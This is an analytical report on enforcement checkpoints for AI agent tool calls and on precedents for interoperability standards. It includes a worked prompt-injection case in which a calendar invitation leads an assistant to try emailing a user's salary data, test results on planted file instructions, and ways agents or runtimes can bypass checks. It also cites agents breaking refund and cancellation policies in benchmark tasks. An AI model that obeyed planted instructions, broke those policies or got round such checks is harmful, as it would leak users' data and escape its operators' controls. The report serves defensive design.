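Each requirement has a test, but the test for the first one is weaker than the requirement. The tester sets a policy that denies an action, submits the action, and confirms that it doesn't run and that a receipt records the refusal. This shows only that the check works on an action that reaches it. A product that covered only one of the shop's two payment tools could pass if the tester picked that one.

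The specification is also inconsistent about failure. Its first requirement forbids any mode that bypasses policy evaluation, but its description of code inside the framework says the code can fail open and only recommends failing closed.

For drift, Errico suggests a formula that compares the original request, r₀, with the current action, aₙ:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

Here "embed" turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When the directions match, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance could be used to flag a refund agent that starts to read salary records. But a 50-dollar refund and a 5,000-dollar refund would probably get almost the same score, so it can't replace the limit.

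### One planted instruction, five places to check

The best place for a check also depends on which fact the decision requires. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant then proposes to read the salary from the personnel system and email it.

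The reference design refuses both calls because the user's task didn't include the personnel system or permission to send email, and because untrusted content prompted both calls. The system doesn't have to recognize the text as an attack. But some enforcement points lack the information to reach that decision about the email.

| Where the check sits | What it can do about the email |
|---|---|
| Beside the model | Block it by tool name and arguments, but not connect it to the invitation unless another component supplies that history |
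| In a wrapper around the email tool | Enforce a rule against outside recipients, but not tell this email from one the user wanted |
| At a gateway in front of the email service | Refuse all outside emails or let this one through, unless the request carries more history |
| In the runtime, with a record of where data came from | Refuse this email for the right reason |
| In the email service | Refuse a call that never passed through the runtime |

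This is a worked example, not an experiment, but the reasoning is sound. The check with the most information about the email depends on the runtime, and the check that is hardest to bypass has little information about why the agent is sending it.

All five enforcement points could use the same message format. If that format had a field for history, the runtime could use it to send the email service a record of the invitation. The service would then have to trust the runtime's record, because a signature on the message would show who wrote the record but not whether it was true.

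Surapani and colleagues also compare ten families of existing mechanisms with seven requirements for agent authorization. Limits on accumulated actions and data have the weakest coverage, and no family provides them more than partially. The mechanisms handle traceable identity, expiry of authority and reliable audit records fairly well inside one organization but fail between organizations.

The researchers give only sandboxing their top rating for independent enforcement at runtime, and only for effects on the host machine. One of their most urgent priorities is a standard enforcement protocol that ensures complete mediation across frameworks. This supports the case for a common checkpoint, but a common schema alone would not be enough.

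### What the PCAS experiment tested

PCAS, the research system that Uchibeke cites as evidence for deterministic checks, shows how much a check can do when a trustworthy runtime supplies it with detailed information. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how PCAS adds monitoring code to an existing agent. The code records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier events it depended on. Before an action runs, a reference monitor applies the policy to the action and everything it depends on.

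One of their retail rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method. The graph contains that method only after the agent has looked up the order. If the agent skips the lookup, the monitor blocks the refund and returns a message stating what is missing. A check that received only the refund call couldn't apply this rule.

The researchers chose six customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, three for an airline and three for a shop. Each task tends to provoke a particular violation, such as cancelling a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. Three models attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. The policy was either in the agent's prompt with nothing enforcing it, or left out of the prompt and enforced by PCAS.

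| Model | Passed with the policy in the prompt | Passed with PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 90 (48%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |

The figures are task pass rates, though the researchers call the result an improvement in policy compliance. No policy-breaking action ran in any of the 90 enforced attempts, and the six failures came from other mistakes. The 48% isn't typical of ordinary work, because the researchers picked tasks that tempt agents to break rules.

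In one case, the model did worse with PCAS. GPT-5.2 passed the flight-booking task in two of five attempts with PCAS, compared with four of five with the policy in its prompt. The researchers attribute this to reasoning errors, but with five attempts the difference could easily be chance. The PCAS runs also left the policy out of the prompt. A third condition with both the prompt and the enforcement would have separated the effect of adding enforcement from the effect of removing the policy. It is also the setup a sensible company would deploy.

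In a smaller test, Palumbo and colleagues planted instructions in a file that an agent had to read. All five attacks succeeded when the agent's only protection was a warning in its prompt. None of 15 attempts succeeded under three versions of the enforced policy, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time. Enforcement made the customer-service tasks take about 20% longer, mainly because agents had to retry after a refusal.

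This is good evidence that a check outside the model works better than instructions inside it, as APort's banking game also suggested. But the design assumes every action passes through the monitoring code, so the results don't show whether the check would hold in an untrustworthy runtime. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that can run arbitrary code may communicate through channels the graph doesn't record. They recommend sandboxing or more monitoring for such agents, and say that every system based on interception has the same limitation.

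### Pairing the check with a sandbox

Moving the whole check to the edge of the machine also has a drawback. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that handles every event entering or leaving an agent's environment. The monitor can only estimate where the data in an outgoing message came from, and nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that has to answer at once will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Kairos can instead hold an action and decide later, which would suit a refund because refunds can usually wait a few minutes. If the monitor then refuses the action, it must notify the agent, which might otherwise tell the customer that the money is on its way.

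A company can also combine the two positions. The shop could put its agent in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to a gateway, and give only the gateway the payment credential. A hook in the runtime would supply the conversation and the history. If the hook failed, the gateway would still apply the 100-dollar limit.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) built a gate of this kind and compared ways to make sure actions reach it. The lightest puts the check at the one place where a framework runs its tools, and scans the code for calls that bypass it. The scan catches accidental gaps but can't guarantee that none remain. The strongest uses the kernel or the network to ensure that tools can reach only the gate. The network version worked with every framework in the test, though it takes more effort to set up. Isolation is therefore a framework-neutral protection that needs no agreement among framework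 makers.

The shop should also treat facts differently depending on their source. The gateway can read the amount from the call it is about to forward and the customer's identity from a signed token, but it has to accept the conversation history from the runtime. A cautious policy would let facts from the runtime add reasons to refuse a refund but never raise the limit. A false history could then deprive the shop of an extra safeguard, but it could not increase the amount the gateway allows. A common schema could support this policy by marking the source of each field.

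### What a standard would have to state

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects a system can block. A schema that doesn't state where that boundary lies therefore guarantees little. Two vendors could produce identical messages even if one covers every route to the payment company and the other covers only MCP calls.

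The decision software comes with more than 13,000 tests across ten specifications, according to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a reference page on the software. Such tests can show that it follows its specifications, but even more thorough testing wouldn't show that a particular shop's runtime consults it before every refund.

Some proposals address enforcement. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, an Internet-Draft, places the enforcement process outside the environment in which the agent runs, so that the agent has less influence over decisions about it. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence*, a draft from September 2026, sets testable requirements for evidence about instructions to stop an agent or revoke its authority, but it doesn't define a protocol for sending those instructions.

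A useful conformance test would examine the whole deployment. The vendor would list every route from the agent to the resource and say which ones the check covers. The fake-payment test could then verify the list, because a refund that appears in the service's records but not in the check's log bypassed the check. Frameworks would not need to share a hook, but a common identifier for each refund would make the two sets of records much easier to match.

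A neutral format could do more if the payment company refused any refund that arrived without a signed permit for that exact action, like the permits Faramesh issues. A runtime that skipped the check would have no permit, so the refund would fail whatever framework the shop used. The payment company would have to verify permits for thousands of shops, and it is unlikely to support a different format for each framework.

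## What earlier interoperability standards show

Software makers and regulators have had to decide how much to put into a shared interface before, in access control, operating systems, banking and software monitoring. None of those decisions involved AI agents, but enough years have passed to see how they turned out.

### XACML and the missing enforcement points

XACML, which OASIS approved in 2003, standardized authorization requests before AuthZEN did. The current version, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0*, dates from January 2013. XACML covers more than AuthZEN because it defines the language in which a company writes its policies as well as the messages between enforcement points and decision points.

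The smallest unit of that language is a rule, which has a target (the requests it applies to), an optional condition and an effect (permit or deny). Rules are grouped into policies, and policies into policy sets. At each level, the policy writer chooses a combining algorithm, which decides the result when the parts disagree. For a small refund on an account with a fraud flag, "deny-overrides" applies the fraud rule, while "first-applicable" applies whichever rule comes first. Claude Code and Dapr differ in much the same way, but anyone who reads a XACML policy can see which method it uses.

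The decision point returns one of four answers: permit, deny, "not applicable" if no rule covers the request, or "indeterminate" if an error occurs, such as a missing value. XACML is precise but wordy. Every value in a policy has a data type, and every value taken from the request also has a category and an identifier, so testing whether a refund is at most 100 dollars takes about ten lines of XML.

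OASIS let companies name their own attributes and decide where to put the enforcement points. Building those enforcement points seems to have been the bigger problem.

The argument over XACML's limited uptake peaked in May 2013, when the research firm Forrester published a blog post titled *XACML is dead*. The post gave seven reasons for that verdict, and most have a counterpart for agents.

| Forrester's objection to XACML | How far it applies to agents |
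|---|---|
| Large companies had written their own authorization engines instead | Probably applies; many teams hardcode their rules |
| It assumed that one company manages all the users | Applies; delegation between companies is still unsolved |
| An application often couldn't find out why the decision point refused | Applies less; an AuthZEN answer can include reasons |
| It didn't suit cloud systems with a distant decision point | Applies less; many tools take longer to run than the check |
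| Big software vendors provided no place to plug it in | Applies less; many agent frameworks already have hooks |
| Companies couldn't rebuild their old applications to use it | Applies to old services behind an agent, less to the agent |
| OAuth was simpler and suited mobile apps | Applies; MCP already uses OAuth |

Forrester praised OAuth's simplicity but didn't complain that XACML policies were hard to write. AuthZEN dropped the policy language, so if Forrester was right about XACML's problems, this change fixes only some of them. Forrester's fifth and sixth objections are about missing enforcement points, and a shorter specification would not have created any.

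Other analysts disputed the claim that XACML was dead. The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* (2013) reported that Gartner, a rival firm, argued that companies needed to handle more authorization outside the application and that lighter web connections would make XACML relevant again. KuppingerCole's *Another dead body in IT or is XACML still alive* (2013) argued that software makers were better off using one standard than building a private connector for every product. *Anyone can kill off a protocol a.k.a. XACML isn't dead* made the fair point that anyone who declares a standard dead has to offer an alternative.

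Vendors were waiting for one another to support XACML. In *Is XACML the Esperanto of IT Security?* (Killeen, 2013), the head of marketing at the identity company EmpowerID gave the company's answer to whether it supported the standard: "we will when application vendors do". *Authorization* (2013), written by an engineer who had worked at Credit Suisse when the bank put seed money into Securent, which made one of the first major XACML products, concluded that the standard had fallen short of expectations but was not dead. *XACML* (Helemski, 2017) defended the standard but conceded that it had not achieved widespread adoption.

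AuthZEN kept XACML's split between enforcement and decision. It also kept the parts of XACML's authorization request, renaming "environment" to "context", but reduced the four possible decisions to two. Its working group is drafting a version of XACML's obligations.

Agents differ from earlier XACML deployments mainly in having hooks for authorization checks. In 2013, a company that wanted XACML often had to take apart an application whose authorization rules were mixed into the rest of its code. Many agent runtimes already pause before a tool call, so the most laborious step is partly done. XACML is therefore evidence against requiring one policy language, which none of the current proposals does. It is weaker evidence on whether framework makers would adopt a common authorization query.

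### Linux and the neutral hook

The closest precedent for a common checkpoint is in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and hardware. At a developers' meeting in 2001, the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its access-control system for the kernel. Several other projects had rival systems, and each had to maintain its own changes to the kernel.

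Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) explain in *Linux Security Modules* that stronger access controls had failed to enter mainstream operating systems partly because security experts couldn't agree on which one was right. *Linux Security Module Framework* recounts that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, seemed to accept the need for a general framework but didn't want to choose among the security systems, partly because he lacked expertise in security policy. He asked for a way to make each system a module that plugs into the kernel.

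With Linux Security Modules (LSM), a request to open a file goes through these steps:

1. The program asks the kernel to open the file.
2. The kernel finds its internal record of the file and applies the ordinary permission checks.
3. Just before granting access, the kernel calls a hook and passes it that record.
4. The security module applies its own policy and returns either success or an error.
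5. The kernel opens the file or refuses.

Most hooks can only deny what the kernel would otherwise allow, so a carelessly written module can't easily make the system more permissive. The kernel's records also include a security field where a module can store its own labels, which the kernel doesn't interpret. The shared interface therefore specifies only where the kernel calls a module, what it passes to the module and how the module responds. Module developers choose the policy, the labels and the policy language.

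Wright and colleagues reported that the framework supported a wide variety of modules with little change to the kernel's source code and little loss of speed. It was still an add-on in 2002, but the kernel released at the end of 2003 included it.

The benefits of neutrality took longer to appear. For roughly five years SELinux was the only large access-control module in the standard kernel, and some developers wanted to remove the framework because only one module seemed to use it. *MP 4*, a 2021 University of Illinois course assignment, lists AppArmor and several others among the modules the kernel had since accepted. Today Red Hat's version of Linux uses SELinux by default and Ubuntu uses AppArmor, and both use the same hooks. A standards body that judged the Linux framework after two years might well have abandoned it, and a common checkpoint for agents may also need more time than that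 to show its value.

Even with an agreed set of hooks, a sensitive operation could go unchecked. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, observed that developers had put much effort into defining the interface but little into checking where the hooks were placed. They used an automated tool to trace whether sensitive operations in the kernel always came after a check, and found an exploitable flaw. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel looked the file up by its number, passed it to the hook, then looked the number up again before setting the lock. Between the two lookups, another part of the program could attach a different file to that number, so the lock would apply to a file that no hook had checked.

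An agent runtime could make the same mistake with a refund. If it submits a $50 refund for authorization and then rereads the arguments from a file the agent can edit, the payment service may receive a call for $5,000, even though the authorization request and the decision both conform to the standard.

*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) compares hooks inside the kernel with an older method that intercepts requests at its edge. Hooks inside the kernel are faster and more secure, but it is harder to verify that they cover everything. The choice between a hook in an agent's runtime and a gateway outside it involves a similar trade-off. Edwards and colleagues looked for misplaced hooks by recording what the kernel did as it ran, which can reveal mistakes only on the code paths that the test programs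 use.

Some developers never adopted LSM. The developer of RSBAC, a rival system, objected that LSM supported only additional restrictions, whereas RSBAC also changed how the kernel did some things, such as deleting files securely. Those features would have needed separate kernel changes anyway. The developer of grsecurity, another set of security changes, objected that LSM's hooks could help an attacker insert a malicious module. The first objection resembles Anthropic's worry about protections that don't fit a common interface. LSM succeeded without these developers, but users of their systems got little from it.

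LSM also doesn't provide a complete audit log. According to a reference page from EPFL, the kernel sometimes rejects a request before it reaches any hook, and recording those attempts would require many more hooks. An agent framework that rejects a malformed refund request before calling its hook would leave the same gap in the shop's records.

Linux Security Modules (LSM) had two advantages that agents lack. First, one group of maintainers could add hooks to the kernel for everyone, while agent frameworks have dozens of separate owners. Second, the kernel already had a common vocabulary, so nobody had to negotiate an action schema. "Open this file for writing" means the same thing on every Linux machine. The Linux experience supports a common pause before a tool call, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a policy can interpret the call once the runtime has paused.

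### Open banking in Britain and the European Union

Banking comes closer to an experiment. The United Kingdom and the European Union both gave customers the right to let other companies read their bank accounts and start payments from them, but only the UK also chose the interface.

*The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*, issued by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, required nine large banks to set up and pay for an organization that would write common standards for the programming interface (API), data formats, login security, permissions, and customer redress. The banks also had to appoint an independent trustee, approved by the regulator, and obey the trustee's written directions.

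The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks to give access but let them choose the interface. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), the EU did not set a single standard because it wanted to avoid holding back competition and innovation. Industry groups then wrote several standards. TrueLayer, a company that connects apps to banks, lists three in *PSD2*: those from the Berlin Group, STET and PolishAPI. The Berlin Group claimed in 2022 that over 75% of banks used its standard, but that standard allowed variations, and some banks followed no shared standard.

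The Commission's assessment provides most of the figures for a comparison. The UK user count comes from the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision*.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Interface standards | One for the nine banks | At least three, plus individual banks' designs |
| Banks involved | Nine under the order | About 4,000 |
| Users in 2022 | Over 6 million, or about 9% of the population | About 20 million in six countries, or about 7% of their population |
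| Calls that failed | 0.68% in September 2022 | No central figure |
| Cost of building the interfaces | Over £150 million | Perhaps €2.2 billion |

The gap in uptake between Britain and the EU is smaller than Britain's reputation as a leader implies. The percentages are rough, because the EU figure is a market researcher's estimate and the two counts may define a user differently. The Commission describes British adoption as only "somewhat higher".

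Reliability can't be compared fairly because nobody collected a failure rate for the EU. Britain's rate of 0.68% is a good result, although with about a billion successful calls a month it still means nearly seven million failures. For the EU, the Commission had only complaints from companies that used the banks' interfaces. They reported missing data, error codes and slow repairs, and some went back to logging in through the banks' customer websites. The EU figure is missing partly because the EU left the interface open, so no single organization ran a system that could count the failures.

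Having several interfaces also created a market for aggregators, firms that built connections to many banks and sold other companies access through one interface. Security vendors could do the same for agent frameworks, and the shop would then pay for translation that a common interface might have made unnecessary. Companies that had worked in both places generally told the Commission that Britain's more standardized approach had caused fewer problems.

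However, the two places differed in more than the number of interfaces:

- Britain had one implementation body and far fewer supervisors, and didn't have to deal with cross-border services.
- The trustee could press individual banks. In April 2019, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019), the regulator issued formal directions to five of the nine for missing deadlines.
- The UK applied PSD2 as well, so its common interface came on top of the EU's rules.
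- Customers' habits may have differed.

So the British result could have come from the common interface, the trustee or both. Even with a trustee, the work was slow. By January 2023, six of the nine banks had met every requirement, according to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*. The cost far exceeded the regulator's first estimate of £20 million.

The British system has kept growing. PYMNTS's *Open Banking Reaches 1 Billion Payment Milestone in the UK* (2026) reports 2.81 billion calls and 40.1 million payments in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Open banking presents £43bn opportunity for UK economy if warnings are heeded* gives 17.51 million live user connections early in the year. One person can have several connections, so that number isn't directly comparable with the 6 million users of 2022.

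### Why the EU still has no single interface

By 2022 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, had concluded that the lack of a single standard had led to differing interfaces and a lot of extra work, PYMNTS reported. It recommended a common standard. The Commission agreed that this could be highly effective but rejected it, mainly because of the cost.

The Commission estimated what it would cost for the EU to impose the most popular standard, assuming 85% of banks already used it by then. The other 15% would abandon work that had cost about €330 million and spend about €250 million on replacements. Banks that already used the standard would spend about €140 million to remove their variations, bringing total new spending to about €390 million.

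The first of these figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the banks had already spent that money and couldn't recover it under any option. The better comparison is between €390 million in new spending and the €190 million banks would spend under the Commission's chosen option, which specified minimum data and functions in more detail. All these numbers rest on very limited information from the banks, and the Commission noted that banks seeking compensation had a reason to report high costs. The Commission also worried that a fixed standard would shut out better ones later. Many of the companies that preferred the British approach thought it was too late for the EU to copy it.

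The resulting law is nearly complete. Financier Worldwide's *Open banking and open finance* explains that the 2023 proposal would require almost all banks to offer a dedicated interface but did not set a single standard. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes stronger enforcement against banks that obstruct access. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee has since approved the package, with a final vote tentatively set for 14 December. Most of the rules would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

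EU lawmakers examined the British example and still left the choice of interface open, which supporters of outcome standards can cite. But because general outcomes had not been enough, the lawmakers made them much more detailed and strengthened enforcement. The European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), the agreed text of the new directive, acknowledges that countries interpreted PSD2 differently and that this distorted competition. An American regulator that told companies only to "prevent unauthorized tool calls" could face similar disagreements over what counts as unauthorized.

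An interface standard wouldn't have solved everything either. Interviewed in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), the lawyer Scott McInnes attributes the EU's disappointing uptake to technology, enforcement and incentives. Banks couldn't charge for the interfaces they had to build, which mostly benefited potential competitors, so many did the minimum. The new rules don't change these incentives.

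Framework makers may not resist standardization as the banks did. A common checkpoint could make it easier for customers to leave, but it could also make companies more willing to use agents at all. A bank interface describes accounts and payments, which banks had already largely standardized, whereas agents call hundreds of thousands of different tools. The British figures also measure whether calls succeed, not whether a common interface prevents unauthorized payments, which is what the shop wants to know.

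### OpenTelemetry and the slow work of naming

Fogel compares the Agent Control Standard to OpenTelemetry, which was created to fix a compatibility problem in tracing. Companies use tracing to follow one request through many connected programs. Each program records a "span", with a start time, an end time and some details, and the monitoring software joins the spans to show the request's path. For years each monitoring vendor had its own code for this, so a company that changed vendors had to change its programs.

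Two neutral projects tried to fix the problem. OpenTracing defined a common set of functions for programmers to call and left each vendor to record and send the data. OpenCensus, which Google released in 2018, also supplied working libraries and covered both traces and measurements such as memory use.

Having two neutral options, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, defeated much of the purpose of neutrality. Developers of a popular database library could support one project or do the work twice to support both. If an application used one library that supported OpenTracing and another that supported OpenCensus, the trace could break between them. Many developers reasonably waited to see which project would win. In 2019 the leaders of both projects agreed to merge them into OpenTelemetry and promised bridges to keep existing code working.

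The merger succeeded, and most large monitoring vendors now accept OpenTelemetry data. But parts of the standard matured at very different speeds. The project declared the core of its tracing specification stable in early 2021. It settled the names for the details of a web request in November 2023 and those for a database call in 2025. In 2025 it still labelled its names for AI agents and their tool calls as under development.

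The names for web requests show why this took so long. Early versions recorded the method of a request as `http.method`, and the stable version calls it `http.request.method`. A chart that counts only the old name misses every program that has switched, so the project let programs send both names during the transition. The vocabulary for web requests took over two and a half years longer to settle than the tracing specification, even though web requests have had a written standard since the 1990s. A shared vocabulary for refunds, deletions and permission changes therefore probably won't come quickly.

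Mistakes also do more harm in authorization than in monitoring. If a chart misses some requests, an engineer can correct it next week and may still recover the data. If the shop's policy looks for `refund.amount` and a tool sends `payment.amount`, a permissive policy allows the payout immediately. A project for agents could safely publish a provisional vocabulary and rename the fields later only if decision points refused requests with field names they didn't recognize.

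### How much the four cases can support

The neutral parts of earlier standards that spread most widely were small. LSM provided a common set of hooks, and OpenTelemetry's format became useful years before its naming conventions were stable. XACML offered far more from the start and was much less successful. This history favours standardizing the pause before a tool call, the basic structure of the authorization request and a yes-or-no answer, then adding vocabularies for particular kinds of action as they mature.

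But another explanation fits at least as well. In the cases that went better, somebody could get the interface installed.

| Case | What was common | Who could get it installed |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | Question, answer and policy language | Each application vendor separately |
| Linux Security Modules | Hooks and their answers | The kernel's maintainers |
| UK open banking | Interface, security rules and redress | A regulator with legal powers |
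| EU open banking | The right of access | National supervisors, who left the interface to banks |
| OpenTelemetry | Functions and data format, then names | Large vendors and open-source projects that agreed to cooperate |

Britain's banks adopted open banking standards because they had to, even though the standards were not small. XACML may have struggled because it was too large or because nobody could make application vendors support it, and these cases don't show which. If the second explanation is right, AuthZEN's short specification won't spread on its own, and its adoption will depend more on what a few large framework makers decide than on its design.

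The cases are more consistent on timing. Torvalds asked for a framework after several projects had built rival systems and shown what they needed from the kernel. OpenTelemetry's designers could learn from two earlier attempts. The EU considered a common interface only after thousands of banks had built their own, and found the change too expensive. The best time to standardize is probably after several designs exist but before many companies depend on them, although that point is much easier to recognize afterwards.

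Four cases are very little evidence for these conclusions. People remember these standards because they succeeded or caused a public argument, while small neutral interfaces that nobody adopted left few records, so the link between small scope and success may partly reflect which cases are well known. None of the four cases includes a measurement of security incidents before and after the change. The cases are more useful for identifying known ways to fail, such as a hook that checks one file while the kernel locks another, than for predicting whether a common agent interface would succeed.

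## Whether it is too early, and who would control the standard

Developers can already choose among several designs for checking an agent's actions, but few of the designs are finished. The OpenID Foundation has a final version of AuthZEN's question and answer, while its additions for human approval and MCP calls are still drafts. In the documentation for Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft numbers its Agent Control Specification 0.3.1-beta. The Agent Control Standard began as a public preview, with a plan that left a sample guardian program for version 1 and support for `deny` and `modify` inside MCP itself for version 3. (Some contributors have moved faster, and the Claude Code adapter can already deny an action.)

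A company that builds now on either of these two hook specifications should expect to rewrite some of its work. The risk is higher with the proposals for describing actions and carrying an agent's authority, because many of them were each posted to the IETF by one person.

### Drafts that anyone can post

An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It expires after six months unless the author posts a new version, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". A draft normally becomes an internet standard only after a working group adopts it and reaches rough consensus on it, and the IETF's steering group approves it.

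No working group backed Schrock's action identifier in July, and Schrock intended it as an informational document, not a standard. The July version expires on 20 January 2027. *Further considerations on AI Agent Authentication and Authorization Based on OAuth Extension* (Yao, 2025) expired in April 2026 before any group adopted it. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a signed credential that lists what an agent may do, within what limits and for how long. Kroehl labels the draft an independent submission, which can be published without the IETF agreeing on its content. A vendor that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may therefore be referring to a text that only its author has endorsed.

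Nobody seems to have an exact count of these drafts. At an OAuth working group meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in the previous six months and called the number overwhelming, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). He had asked Claude to find and assess them because there was too much for one person to read. In August, Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reported more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone. That figure may come from a list of more than 70 links that Fletcher was also tracking, some of them to mailing lists and LinkedIn posts, so the number of drafts may not have doubled over the summer.

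Both counts also include drafts about tokens and delegation that have little to do with checking a tool call before it runs. All 32 of Fletcher's drafts cited existing foundational and working-group documents, so they at least build on the same base.

One draft on agent authorization has gone further. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents, and where gaps remain. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption gives the text more authority, but it doesn't give the shop a format for describing a refund, because Kasselman and colleagues chose not to define a new protocol.

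### What the IETF has agreed to work on

The IETF has discussed agents for about a year. Its *Agentic AI communications* (January 2026) describes a side meeting in Montreal and an informal charter for a possible working group. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* lists a March session to coordinate the proposals, though the organizers didn't intend to form a working group from it.

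By 22 October, the IETF had approved a charter for one new group, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (DAWN, 2026). It will work out how a client finds an agent and learns what the agent offers. The target for submitting its protocol for approval is December 2027. DAWN may help a customer's agent find the shop's refund agent, but it won't determine whether either agent is allowed to move money.

The OAuth group's task is closer to this problem. Its charter text, in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol*, includes new mechanisms for authorizing automated agents that act for users, including across organizations. This could produce better tokens, and tokens are where delegation between companies fails today. The shop would still need a way for its five runtimes to request an authorization decision for each call.

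A third effort, on agent communication protocols, shows both how much demand there is and how little agreement. On 23 July in Vienna, the organizers asked attendees a series of questions by show of hands, and the draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record the answers:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
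| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three times as many people rejected the scope as accepted it, yet most wanted the group. One organizer pointed out that some may have meant the scope was incomplete rather than wrong. The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who hopes for a working standard soon, because more than three people offered to write or review drafts for every one who offered to implement the result.

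The show of hands was not a decision, and the chairs took the question of scope to a mailing list. Even if the group forms, its organizers don't plan for it to settle authorization. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, one of the presenters, expected the OAuth group to define what an agent may do and how to communicate that policy. Kathleen Moriarty objected that OAuth had turned out not to fit. So far, none of this work covers the message between a hook and a decision point, which is covered by the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN.

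That division of labour isn't necessarily a problem. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C, the web's main standards body, than readers might expect. One IETF group, for instance, covers how publishers state whether AI systems may use their content, and another covers how websites authenticate automated visitors. The clearest overlap in agent authorization is between the two projects called ACS, both of which are outside the IETF and the W3C.

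### Two projects called ACS

The Agent Control Standard came out six days before Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials. The overlap looks accidental, because six days is probably too short for either project to have chosen its name in response to the other. The Agent Control Standard also grew out of the Agent Observability Standard, so only one word of its name had to change.

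The two standards' shared purpose, to put a common checkpoint in every runtime, is a bigger problem than their shared initials. If the shop's contract requires suppliers to "support ACS", two suppliers could comply by supporting different standards and be unable to work together. Developers faced a similar choice between OpenTracing and OpenCensus before the two merged.

The two designs could fit together fairly well. The guardian program in the Agent Control Standard could use Microsoft's engine to make its decisions. Both designs have `allow` and `deny`, and Microsoft's `escalate` and `transform` could become `ask` and `modify`. `warn` has no equivalent, so the guardian would have to allow the action and log the warning separately. The Agent Control Standard has a hook for writes to an agent's memory, but Microsoft's design has no interception point for them, so the guardian would need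 another set of rules for poisoned memory.

An adapter could handle most of this, but it wouldn't settle who controls changes to the two formats. If Microsoft added a sixth verdict, the guardian's developers would have to decide what to do with it, and the shop would depend on two release schedules.

### Five differences within Microsoft's own design

Microsoft's format has also split from itself. The Agent Governance Toolkit contains its own copy of the Agent Control Specification's engine, and the toolkit's developers list five ways in which that copy differs from the original, or "upstream", version:

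| Subject | What the toolkit changed | Possible effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an action | It replaced separate "effects" with the verdict `transform` | A rule that reduces refunds to 100 dollars may need rewriting |
| Human approval | It added a section to the manifest for the approval system | The original engine may need a separate connection to the supervisor |
| Cedar | It added Cedar as a built-in policy language | Cedar rules may need extra code on the original engine |
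| Evidence | It added optional evidence fields to verdicts and telemetry | Probably little |
| Combining manifests | It finds and merges the files before the engine reads them | The same files might combine differently elsewhere |

The first difference could cost the shop money. Suppose its policy for the original version returns `allow` for a 5,000-dollar refund, with an effect that reduces the amount to 100 dollars. The toolkit's engine doesn't use effects, so it might reject the unfamiliar field and block the refund, or it might ignore the field and allow the full 5,000 dollars. The shop would have to test this before moving the policy. The version number might not reveal the problem, because the toolkit's schema requires only that the manifest's version field not be empty.

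This is beta software, and the changes look like improvements. `transform` is safer than an effect attached to `allow`, because an adapter that doesn't recognize the verdict can refuse the action. Listing the differences is also good practice, since most projects leave users to discover them. But Agent Governance Toolkit had all five differences in June, when Microsoft announced a specification whose main selling point is that developers can write a policy once and use it everywhere. The developers also treat the toolkit's own text as authoritative for its engine, so "Agent Control Specification" could refer to two sets of rules even within Microsoft's work.

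This single case is better evidence of how quickly a beta changes than of how rival companies would behave. Finalizing a specification would reduce the problem but not remove it. For example, AuthZEN's core is final, but the Dutch government's profile is still a fork of an earlier draft.

### Who can change the text

Employees of companies that sell agent security or identity products write most of these documents. This is normal in standards work, because those companies employ the experts and can give them time to do it. It becomes a problem when one company can change the text alone, or when a buyer who adopts one document is committed to the same author's other work.

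In Agent Control Standard's launch announcement, the organizers promised that no single company would own or control the specification. Both coordinators worked at Zenity, but the standard has since moved to OWASP, so Zenity's formal control has probably weakened.

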